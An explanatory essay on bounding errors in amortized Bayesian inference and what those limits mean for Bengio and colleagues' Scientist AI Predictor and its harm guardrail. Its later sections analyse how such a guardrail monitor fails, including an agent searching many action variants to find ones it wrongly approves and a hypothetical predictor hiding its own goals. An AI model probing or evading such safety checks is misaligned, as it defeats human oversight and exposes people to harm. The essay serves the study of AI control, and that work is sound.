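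A gap of 0.02 nats allows an error of up to 0.1 in the probability of an event, and guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point requires a gap of at most 0.0002 nats. From 2 nats upwards the limit is 1 or more, which gives no information because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The smallest inference gap among Cremer and colleagues' six main image models was 2.77 nats, and at that size even a sharper inequality for large gaps, √(1 − e^(−KL)), allows an error of 0.97. These limits apply to every event involving any of the 50 latent variables. If p and q both had independent coordinates and the gap were spread evenly over them, the error for an event involving one variable would be at most 0.17, but the spread can't be determined from the total gap.

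The gap can also be small when q misses a rare event completely. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%, and q assigns it zero but is otherwise proportional to p. The reverse KL is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. The forward KL is infinite, but only because q assigns exactly zero. If q instead assigns the event a probability of one in a million, the forward KL is just 0.08 nats, although q understates the risk by a factor of 10,000. If the event costs $1 million, the expected loss under q is $1 instead of $10,000.

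Means and variances can be even further off, because they depend on how extreme the unlikely values are. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2019) gives examples in which the reverse KL stays below 0.12 nats while the true variance exceeds the approximate one by an arbitrarily large factor. In another example, the KL stays below 0.9 nats while the means differ by arbitrarily many posterior standard deviations.

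Averaging over inputs loosens the limit further. If the average gap is 0.01 nats, up to 10% of inputs could have a gap of 0.1 nats, which allows an error of 0.22, or 1% could have a gap of 1 nat, which allows an error of 0.71.

### Calibration on simulated data

BDMC and Domke's check measure KL divergences on simulated data, but they need a formula for the joint density. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) needs only a simulator and draws from the network. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe the procedure:

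1. Draw z from the prior and simulate x from it.
2. Draw several values, say nine, from the network's posterior for x.
3. Count how many of the nine are below the true z.
4. Repeat for many simulated datasets and plot the counts.

If the network returns the exact posterior, the true z and the nine draws come from the same distribution, so the ten possible counts are equally likely. Posteriors that are too narrow produce too many very low and very high counts, and posteriors that are too wide produce too many in the middle. A lopsided plot indicates bias.

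A network that ignores x and always returns the prior also passes SBC, since the true z comes from the prior too. At the clinic, this network would tell every patient that their chance of illness is 1%, which is correct on average. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) fixes this by ranking a quantity that depends on x as well as z, such as the likelihood p(x|z). Suppose z has a standard normal prior and x is z plus noise of variance 1. The true z then has a higher likelihood than a draw from the prior 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a draw from the exact posterior. SBC can in principle detect any mismatch, but only if the analyst chooses the right quantities to rank.

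SBC can also miss errors that cancel out, such as an upward bias for some datasets and a downward bias for others. Talts and colleagues say that SBC offers no guarantee for any single observation. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that even exact Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior. Rare failures also take many simulations to find. If a network fails on one input in a thousand, it takes about 3,000 simulated datasets to have a 95% chance of including even one failure.

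### Regions with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction turns a network's answers into regions that contain the true value with a guaranteed frequency. *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (Patel, McNamara and colleagues, 2023) applies it to amortized posteriors. For 90% coverage, an analyst could simulate 999 new pairs of z and x, compute the score 1/q(z|x) for each, and take the 900th smallest score as a threshold. The region for a new x contains every z whose score is at or below the threshold.

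A new pair from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 999 scores, so the region contains the true z with a probability of at least 90%, and at most 90.1% if the scores are continuous. This holds however bad the network is, because a bad network gets larger regions. Patel and colleagues therefore compare several networks and keep the one with the smallest regions. They then simulate new pairs to reset the threshold, because reusing the pairs used to choose the network would break the guarantee.

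Good coverage doesn't mean that q is close to the posterior, because the network that always returns the prior gets the same guarantee. Coverage can also be very uneven. If the clinic answers "healthy" for every patient, it is right 99% of the time overall, 84.6% of the time for patients who test positive, and never for patients who are ill. The method can guarantee coverage separately for groups the analyst defines in advance, but not for each input.

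Average coverage is enough for some purposes. When astronomers combine posteriors from 10,000 observations to test one cosmological model, for example, the overall frequency of errors matters more than which observations they affect.

### Checks on one observed dataset

*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts SBC to a particular dataset. The analyst draws z from the network's posterior for the observed data, rather than from the prior, and simulates additional data from that z. The analyst then gives the network the observed and simulated data together and checks where z ranks among draws from the resulting posterior. The test therefore concentrates on parameter values that are plausible given the observed data. It takes only seconds with an amortized network.

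They demonstrated the difference with MCMC on a model of 50 groups with five measurements each. The model has two mathematically equivalent forms, and 500 rounds of ordinary SBC found no problem with either. The new test found errors in one form on a dataset where the groups differed a lot, and in the other form on a dataset where they barely differed.

The test starts from the network's own posterior, so it can miss an error that stays consistent as data accumulate, though Säilynoja and colleagues consider such errors very unlikely. For example, suppose the data are measurements of a squared velocity, and the network is exact except that it always assigns zero probability to negative velocities. Every velocity the test simulates is then positive, and the network updates correctly among positive values, so it passes. Ordinary SBC would catch the error, because half of the velocities drawn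 from the prior are negative.

#### The importance-weight score

Another check uses the importance weights, w, for a single observation. If q is too narrow, a few draws get very large weights. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest weights (134 of them if there are 2,000 draws). The fitted shape parameter, k̂, measures how heavy the tail is. They consider q close enough to the posterior if k̂ is below 0.5, which indicates that the weights have finite variance. They consider q imperfect but useful if k̂ is between 0.5 and 0.7, and unreliable if it is above 0.7. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) also warns of unstable estimates above 0.7. The thresholds are based partly on experiments, and no theorem converts k̂ into a bound on the KL.

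For Gaussians, k is easy to calculate exactly. When the posterior has a correlation of 0.8, the independent Gaussian with the highest ELBO has k = 0.8, so the score correctly gives a warning. The independent Gaussian whose weights vary least has k = 0.24, even though its inference gap is larger, at 1.98 nats compared with 0.51 for the first. The score mainly measures how well q works as a source of weighted draws, not how close q is to the posterior.

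The k̂ diagnostic also fails when q misses a distant peak. If the posterior has equal peaks at −5 and 5 and q covers only one, even the exact k is 0, the best possible value for weights without an upper limit. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024) did not find k̂ effective for judging its approximations, at least for point estimates of supernova distance.

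#### Bounds on posterior errors

Huggins and colleagues derived actual bounds, starting from an upper bound on log p(x) called the CUBO:

CUBO = ½ log E_q[w²].

The forward KL is provably at most 2(CUBO − ELBO). For the doctor, the CUBO is −2.7903 and the ELBO is −2.9063, so the forward KL is at most 0.232 nats. Its true value is 0.0577 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the doctor's error is then at most 0.34, compared with the actual 0.15.

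A second step combines this limit with the spread of q to bound the Wasserstein distance to the posterior, and therefore the errors in the means and standard deviations. This step is needed because a small KL divergence alone does little to limit those errors. The table gives results for a standard model of coaching effects in eight schools and for a small regression. All the approximations except the last have independent coordinates.

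| Approximation | k̂ | Bound on errors | Actual error, means | Actual error, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools, original form | 0.88 | 983 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Schools, rewritten model | 0.55 | 15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Schools, rewritten, heavier tails | 0.40 | 29 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Regression, fitted with the ELBO | 0.92 | 4.4 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Regression, fitted with the CUBO | 0.34 | 8.4 | under 0.01 | 0.09 |
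| Regression, correlated coordinates | −0.93 | 0.39 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |

The bounds for the schools are too loose to use as error bars, since the posterior's largest standard deviation in any direction is only 9.7. They still rank the three approximations sensibly, whereas k̂ ranks the one with heavier tails above a more accurate one. In the regression, k̂ is also in the acceptable range for the approximation fitted with the CUBO, even though that approximation misses a strong correlation between the coefficients.

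These bounds are valid for one real observation if the analyst knows the average of w² exactly. In practice the analyst estimates it from draws, and the estimate is too low if the draws miss rare, enormous weights. When the posterior has peaks at −5 and 5 and the approximation covers only one, the exact CUBO is 49 nats above log p(x), but the estimate from any feasible sample is 0.69 nats below log p(x), equal to the ELBO. The computed bound on the forward KL is then zero, although the true value is 24 nats. Huggins and colleagues advise checking k̂ before trusting the bound, but k̂ looks perfect here too. Statistical inequalities can add a margin for sampling error, but they require a limit, known in advance, on how large or variable the weights can be.

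### A bound on the amortization gap

*Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) bounds the amortization gap itself for simulators that can't fully reproduce the real data. The network takes a summary s of a dataset and learns from simulated pairs by minimizing the forward KL. The gap at the observed summary, s₀, is the network's forward KL there minus the lowest value the same network could reach with weights chosen for s₀ alone.

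Let d be the distance from a training summary s to s₀, and let w(s) be the weight that training gives to that example, scaled to average 1. (This w is unrelated to the importance weights above.) The bound is

gap ≤ 4C₁E[wd] + 2C₂√E[wd²] + 2C₃E[wd^κ],

where the averages run over the training simulations. C₁ and C₂ reflect how quickly the network's log probabilities change with s. C₃ reflects how quickly the true posterior changes, and κ is the exponent that describes this change.

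The proof compares the trained network with the one that is best at s₀. The trained network has the lowest average loss over the training data, so the other network can beat it at s₀ only if at least one network's loss at s₀ differs from its training average. These differences are small if most of the training weight is near s₀ and both the networks' outputs and the true posterior change slowly with the input.

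The bound assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the average loss with unlimited simulations, so it leaves out the optimization gap. It also leaves out the approximation gap, because it compares the network's output only with the best output the network could produce.

Kelly and colleagues also require κ to be greater than 1. If s varies continuously, this means that the posterior density doesn't change to first order as s moves away from s₀. Even a simple Gaussian example violates this condition. When z has a standard normal prior and x is z plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, the posterior mean is x/2, which changes linearly with x. The proof also works with κ = 1, which this example satisfies over a bounded range of x.

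With that change, the bound is easy to compute for a simple example. Suppose the observed x is 0, all the training data lie within 0.1 of it, and the network returns the exact posterior, so the true gap is zero. The bound is still about 0.3 nats, which is consistent with an error of up to 0.39 in a probability. It is this large because it depends on the spread of the training data, not on the network's actual errors.

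Calculating even this figure requires the true posterior, because the constants involve averages over the posterior at s₀. In real use that posterior is unknown, so the analyst can compute only the distances. Kelly and colleagues call the bound a "design-level guideline". It supports concentrating training near the observed data, but training a new network for each observation gives up most of the benefit of amortization. Kelly and colleagues suggest that future work could cover the neighborhoods of many observed datasets at once.

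The bound does not control errors for summaries that the simulator cannot produce. In one experiment, 200 observations came from a mixture with a 5% component centered on −1, while the model allowed only positive values. Over 100 repetitions, the ordinary network's 95% regions never contained the target parameter value. Concentrating the training near the observed data raised coverage only to 17–19%, depending on the version. Adding an explicit model of the mismatch between simulated and real summaries raised it to 85–98%.

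### When the inputs change

SBC and conformal coverage measure averages over a particular source of data. Suppose a conformal region always contains the true value for 90% of inputs and never does for the other 10%. Its average coverage is 90%, but if the second group becomes half of all inputs, coverage drops to 50%. Säilynoja and colleagues list the lack of performance guarantees under such shifts among the most pressing problems with amortized posteriors.

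If no kind of input is more than c times as common in deployment as in testing, the average gap grows by at most a factor of c. With c = 20, an average gap of 0.01 nats could rise to 0.2 nats. The analyst needs to know c in advance to use this rule, and no finite c exists for inputs that never occurred in testing.

The score k̂ and the bounds of Huggins and colleagues don't have this problem, because the analyst computes them again for each input. But they compare q with the assumed model's posterior, so they can't show that the model still describes the new data.

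Recent proposals for certificates face similar limits. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) tightens a family of guarantees on how often a neural network will misclassify new observations. Most results of this kind require a loss with a known maximum, as misclassification has. KL divergence has no maximum, because a network can give the truth a probability arbitrarily close to zero. The guarantees also cover only the average over new observations.

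*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) addresses shifted inputs to models that make scientific predictions, such as forecasts of fluid flow. A diffusion model estimates how probable each case is under the training data, and a curve fitted to about 64 samples from the new conditions relates that probability to the prediction error. This gives an empirical estimate of a prediction's error, without a proof or a comparison to a posterior. Fitting the curve requires knowing the correct answers for those samples, and about a quarter of the samples lie outside the curve's error band by construction.

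## What the gaps mean for Scientist AI

Scientist AI would rely on one network's probabilities to decide which AI outputs and actions are safe enough to allow. Nobody has yet bounded that network's error. Scientist AI's designers therefore offer a second argument for safety, that dangerous patterns of error are rare.

### From oracle to Predictor

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (an oracle is a system that answers questions but doesn't act). A year later, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* described how such a system should answer a question, by approximating the average of all possible theories' predictions about the world, weighted by the theories' posterior probabilities. No computer can go through every theory, so a neural network would learn to estimate the average directly.

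Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned this into a formal design. Its core is the Predictor, a network that takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y|x), the probability that y is true given x. Its target is the posterior

P_n(y|x) = P₀(y | x, D_n),

where P₀ is a prior that favors simple causal models of the world and D_n is a fixed dataset of n observations.

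Much of the data would be text, which contains false claims, so the design records most texts as facts about who said what, and when. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proved statements count as facts about the world. If a website says that the Earth is flat, the dataset records that the website said so. Whether the Earth is flat is a latent variable, and the Predictor has to give it a probability that fits all the data.

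A second component, the Explainer, proposes a small set of latent statements that bear on a query, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely those statements are and how likely y is if they are true or false. Averaging over several such sets takes longer than using the Predictor's immediate answer but should be more accurate.

Before each answer is released, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm with and without the release. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm, log[p/(1−p)], by a threshold α or more, the user gets no prediction. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system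 withholds it. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the design, wants to use the same kind of check on the actions of other AI systems.

### Where the two gaps appear

The Predictor's error can be divided into an amortization gap and an approximation gap, though Bengio and colleagues don't divide it this way.

For a single true-or-false query, the network outputs one number between 0 and 1. Apart from rounding, it can output any probability except exactly 0 or 1, so the approximation gap is practically zero and the whole error is amortization gap. A richer variational family wouldn't reduce this error, but a larger network, more training or extra computation for the query might.

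The Predictor's answers to different queries can also contradict each other. It might assign a probability of 3% to "the pump fails" and 4% to "the pump fails and the alarm stays silent", although the second can't be more likely than the first. Bengio and colleagues accept that in practice the Predictor will never represent a fully consistent distribution. An analyst can therefore define the Predictor's gap for each query, but not for all its answers at once.

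The approximation gap returns when the system reasons about several latent statements together. The Explainer can supply a graph of which statements depend on which, and this limits the joint distributions the system can represent. For example, the earlier patient with a rash has only disease A (47%), only disease B (47%) or both (5%). The Predictor may correctly give each disease a probability of 53%. But if the graph has no link between A and B, the system treats them as independent. It then gives 28% to both diseases, 50% to exactly one and 22% to neither, even though the patient must have at least one. If a treatment harms patients who have exactly one of the diseases, the system estimates the risk as 50% instead of 95%. Adding a link between A and B would close the gap.

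The Explainer also has an amortization gap, because one network has to propose statements for every query. This gap could be large, as it presumably was for the networks that Zhao and colleagues trained to fill in missing passages of a story.

If the Predictor were exact, a poor choice of intermediate statements would do no harm, because averaging over whether a statement is true would always give the same probability. At the clinic, an exact Predictor would put the chance of a positive test at 5.85% whether or not it considered illness first. The Explainer is useful because the real Predictor isn't exact, and good intermediate statements can break a hard question into easier ones.

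Using only a few draws adds sampling error, which is separate from both gaps. Suppose a hypothesis has a 1% probability, and a harm has a 50% chance of happening if the hypothesis is true and no chance otherwise. The correct risk is 0.5%. If the system draws the hypothesis as true or false ten times and averages the resulting risks, its estimate will be zero 90% of the time. With 100 draws, it will still be zero 37% of the time.

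### Whether the Predictor can adapt to a weak Explainer

Scientist AI trains two components together, so the Predictor might adapt to a weak Explainer as a VAE's decoder adapts to a weak encoder.

The design rules this out in principle. Bengio and colleagues require a loss that is zero only when every answer equals P_n, which depends only on the prior and the dataset. Both stay fixed during training, so the target does too. An ordinary ELBO with a restricted Explainer wouldn't meet this requirement, because its optimum can be a wrong model, like the earlier one that attributed every rash to disease A. But they don't commit to a particular loss function, and real training would stop before the loss reached zero.

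Until then, what the Predictor learns about latent statements depends partly on which ones the Explainer proposes. Suppose a drug has a 50% prior chance of working, and its manufacturer pays half the authors who write about it. Authors praise the drug with probability 0.9 if it works or if the manufacturer paid them, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. After one favorable article, the correct probability that the drug works is 64%. If the Explainer never proposes payment, and the Predictor comes to treat every author as unpaid, its estimate will be 90%.

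One of the design's rules helps with half of this problem. When a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its latent statements. It must therefore propose "the drug works", but not necessarily "the manufacturer paid". Bengio and colleagues expect a large and varied dataset to help with the rest, because a wrong explanation will usually fit other records badly.

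Developers could also compare the Predictor's immediate answer with its average over the Explainer's statements. An exact Predictor would give the same result both ways, so any difference beyond sampling error means there is a mistake. Agreement doesn't rule out a mistake, because both methods can return 90% if both components leave out payment.

### What the accuracy argument assumes

The argument that the Predictor is accurate assumes that it converges to the posterior. With enough training, the share of deployment queries with an error above any fixed size should shrink towards zero.

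Bengio and colleagues use this to derive a property they call epistemic caution. For a level ρ of, say, 2%, a failure is a query on which the Predictor is within 1 percentage point of certainty while the posterior is more than 2 points away from it, for example when the Predictor gives a harm 0.5% and the posterior gives it 3%. Failures are vanishingly rare because each one involves an error of more than 1 point, and the assumption makes such errors vanishingly rare.

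This describes the share of queries that fail and guarantees nothing about any particular query. If one query in 10,000 fails, a system that answers a million queries a day will fail about 100 times a day. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some overconfident answers may remain after any finite amount of training.

They also write that the usual problem of generalizing from training to deployment becomes an optimization problem, because the posterior for the fixed dataset defines the right answer to every query. But training can sample only a small part of the possible queries, and image encoders often did much worse on new images than on their training images. The Predictor may have an advantage over those encoders, since developers could keep generating new queries for it. The design also reserves a minimum share of the training weight for queries about harm, which should make the Predictor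 more accurate on them.

More computation may still not produce convergence in practice, as some posteriors are probably intractable for any network of feasible size.

### A guardrail with a margin for error

Bengio and colleagues propose a safety margin to allow for the remaining error. For example, a simplified guardrail might be allowed to release an output only if the posterior probability of harm is below 1%. If the Predictor's estimates are off by at most δ, the guardrail can safely release only outputs with an estimated risk below 1% − δ.

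With an error bound of 0.5 percentage points, the estimate has to be below 0.5%, which halves the usable range. With a bound of 1 point, no estimate is low enough, and the guardrail has to block everything. A bound of about 0.01 nats on the KL divergence has the same effect, because even an estimate of practically zero is then compatible with a true risk of 1%. The clinic doctor's error was almost seven times as large.

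The actual guardrail uses log-odds, which respond to relative changes in a small risk. If the threshold α is 0.7, the guardrail just allows an action that raises a risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, because this adds 0.69 to the log-odds. If each of the two log-odds estimates can be off by 0.1, their difference can be off by 0.2, so the guardrail should allow only estimated increases below 0.5. If each can be off by 0.35, it has to block every estimated increase. An absolute error of 0.1 percentage points can make a risk of 0.2% look like 0.1%, which hides the doubling. However, both estimates come from the same network, so some of their errors may cancel.

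Bengio and colleagues leave the size of the error to future work, but they describe a way to gauge the Predictor's uncertainty about its own answers by asking it about statements such as "the posterior probability of this harm is below 1%". Given the prior and the data, that statement is either true or false, so an answer of 70% would reflect a lack of computation rather than a lack of data. A guardrail could require an answer of 99%. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the system would estimate how reliable each answer was and could reject questions it couldn't answer reliably.

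But these estimates also come from a trained network, and they can fail on the same queries as the original answers. The earlier network that ignored disease prevalence was badly wrong at the specialist clinic, and nothing in its input would have lowered its confidence there.

Small risks can also add up over many releases. If 1,000 releases each add 0.01 to the log-odds of the same harm, the probability of that harm rises from one in a million to 2.2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the increase in log-odds over a whole deployment. They assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would stay within this limit, and say that developers would have to check that assumption for each harm and each deployment.

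### The argument from rare errors

The main safety theorem doesn't need the Predictor's error to be small. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than A_safe, compared with never answering. They then group all possible Predictors into narrow bands with similar loss and define two quantities:

- R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random.
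- C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band.

The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R, because the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R. If R were 10^−12 and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The proof is short and correct, so the remaining question is whether R and C are small.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users to cause them all severe harm. If these 10,000 errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all of them would be 10^−20,000. They call the figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

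C should be small because the design excludes any training signal that depends on what happens after the Predictor's answers are released. A Predictor never gets a better score for causing an outcome, so training does not directly favor dangerous Predictors. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* makes a related argument that predictors with their own goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

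This is a serious reply to the worry that the Predictor might learn to deceive people, but it is much less reassuring about ordinary mistakes. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, but an amortized network can make coordinated mistakes without any goal, because it uses the same weights for every query. If the chatbot's guardrail fails to recognize gradual manipulation, it may approve all 10,000 dangerous replies for that one reason. If 1% of the Predictors in a band have this flaw, the share of dangerous ones is at least 1%, not 10^−20,000, because the definition of dangerous depends on harm, not intent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the estimate of rarity can collapse if harmful errors line up with common directions of variation among Predictors.

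Some failures need little coordination. For example, suppose a Predictor answers 50% to every query. It gives the same risk of harm with and without a release, so the estimated increase is zero and a guardrail with any positive α approves everything. This may be harmless if the guardrail controls only the Predictor's own answers, since those are useless, but a guardrail that screens another AI system's actions would approve every dangerous one. Adding an absolute limit, such as the 1% in the simplified guardrail, would prevent the failure with this particular Predictor.

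Another AI system could also do the coordinating, by searching for actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. If the guardrail approves one in 10,000 harmful actions, and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 30,000 variations has a 95% chance of finding at least one that passes. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a fully adversarial contest is "hopeless" because no guardrail is perfect. In the longer term, he proposes training the agent and the guardrail as one network, and keeping the agent from optimizing where the guardrail is uncertain. The 2026 paper does not cover adversarial queries or the safety of agents built on the Predictor.

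R and C can't be calculated directly for a real network. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks and searching among those with similar loss for dangerous ones. This search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous networks, but it couldn't prove the claim. They also give a simpler argument that doesn't use C or R. If the exact guardrail is safe, a Predictor that converges to the posterior inherits its safety. This argument depends entirely on the amortization gap shrinking to zero.

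### Criticism and progress

Published criticism of the 2026 paper itself is hard to find. Wiblin interviewed Bengio in April 2026, before the paper came out, and reports two objections from unnamed critics. One is that the approach would be less technically solid in practice than in theory. The other is that AI companies are advancing so quickly and spending so much that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

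An older objection is that even a system trained only to predict might become a consequentialist, meaning that it chooses its outputs for their effects. In the LessWrong discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one participant objects that developers normally fit predictors to past observations, which doesn't require starting with an agent. Another replies that the best predictor of the data is still likely to be a consequentialist, because such systems are more general than collections of heuristics. Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden agent would have to make coordinated errors that raise the loss, and that training wouldn't reward it for the consequences of those errors. They concede that they haven't fully solved the problem of getting a network to reveal everything it has learned.

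LawZero doesn't appear to have published results from a trained Predictor. The 2026 paper contains no experiments. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed three works, and only one reported experiments, which tested whether existing language models can detect changes to their internal activations. The organization started in June 2025 with $40 million from donors and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

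LawZero's first product is likely to be a guardrail for other companies' models, which The Logic's *The Small Team in Montreal Trying to Save the World from AI* describes as the immediate goal. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the early versions would be "scrappy" and that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to them, because they wouldn't meet all its conditions. He still expects them to improve on current monitors. He also said LawZero needs to show on a small scale, such as with smaller or fine-tuned models, that its method makes AI more honest without making it less capable.

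Small-scale tests could also measure the amortization gap if they used problems with a known posterior, as Whitammer and colleagues did with small causal graphs. To test the Predictor in a similar way, researchers could describe a small causal system in ordinary language, ask thousands of questions about it, and compare each answer with the exact probability. This would show how large the errors are, whether they cluster on related questions, and whether the Predictor's reported uncertainty identifies them. The test wouldn't measure errors on real-world questions, because nobody can compute the posterior for those.
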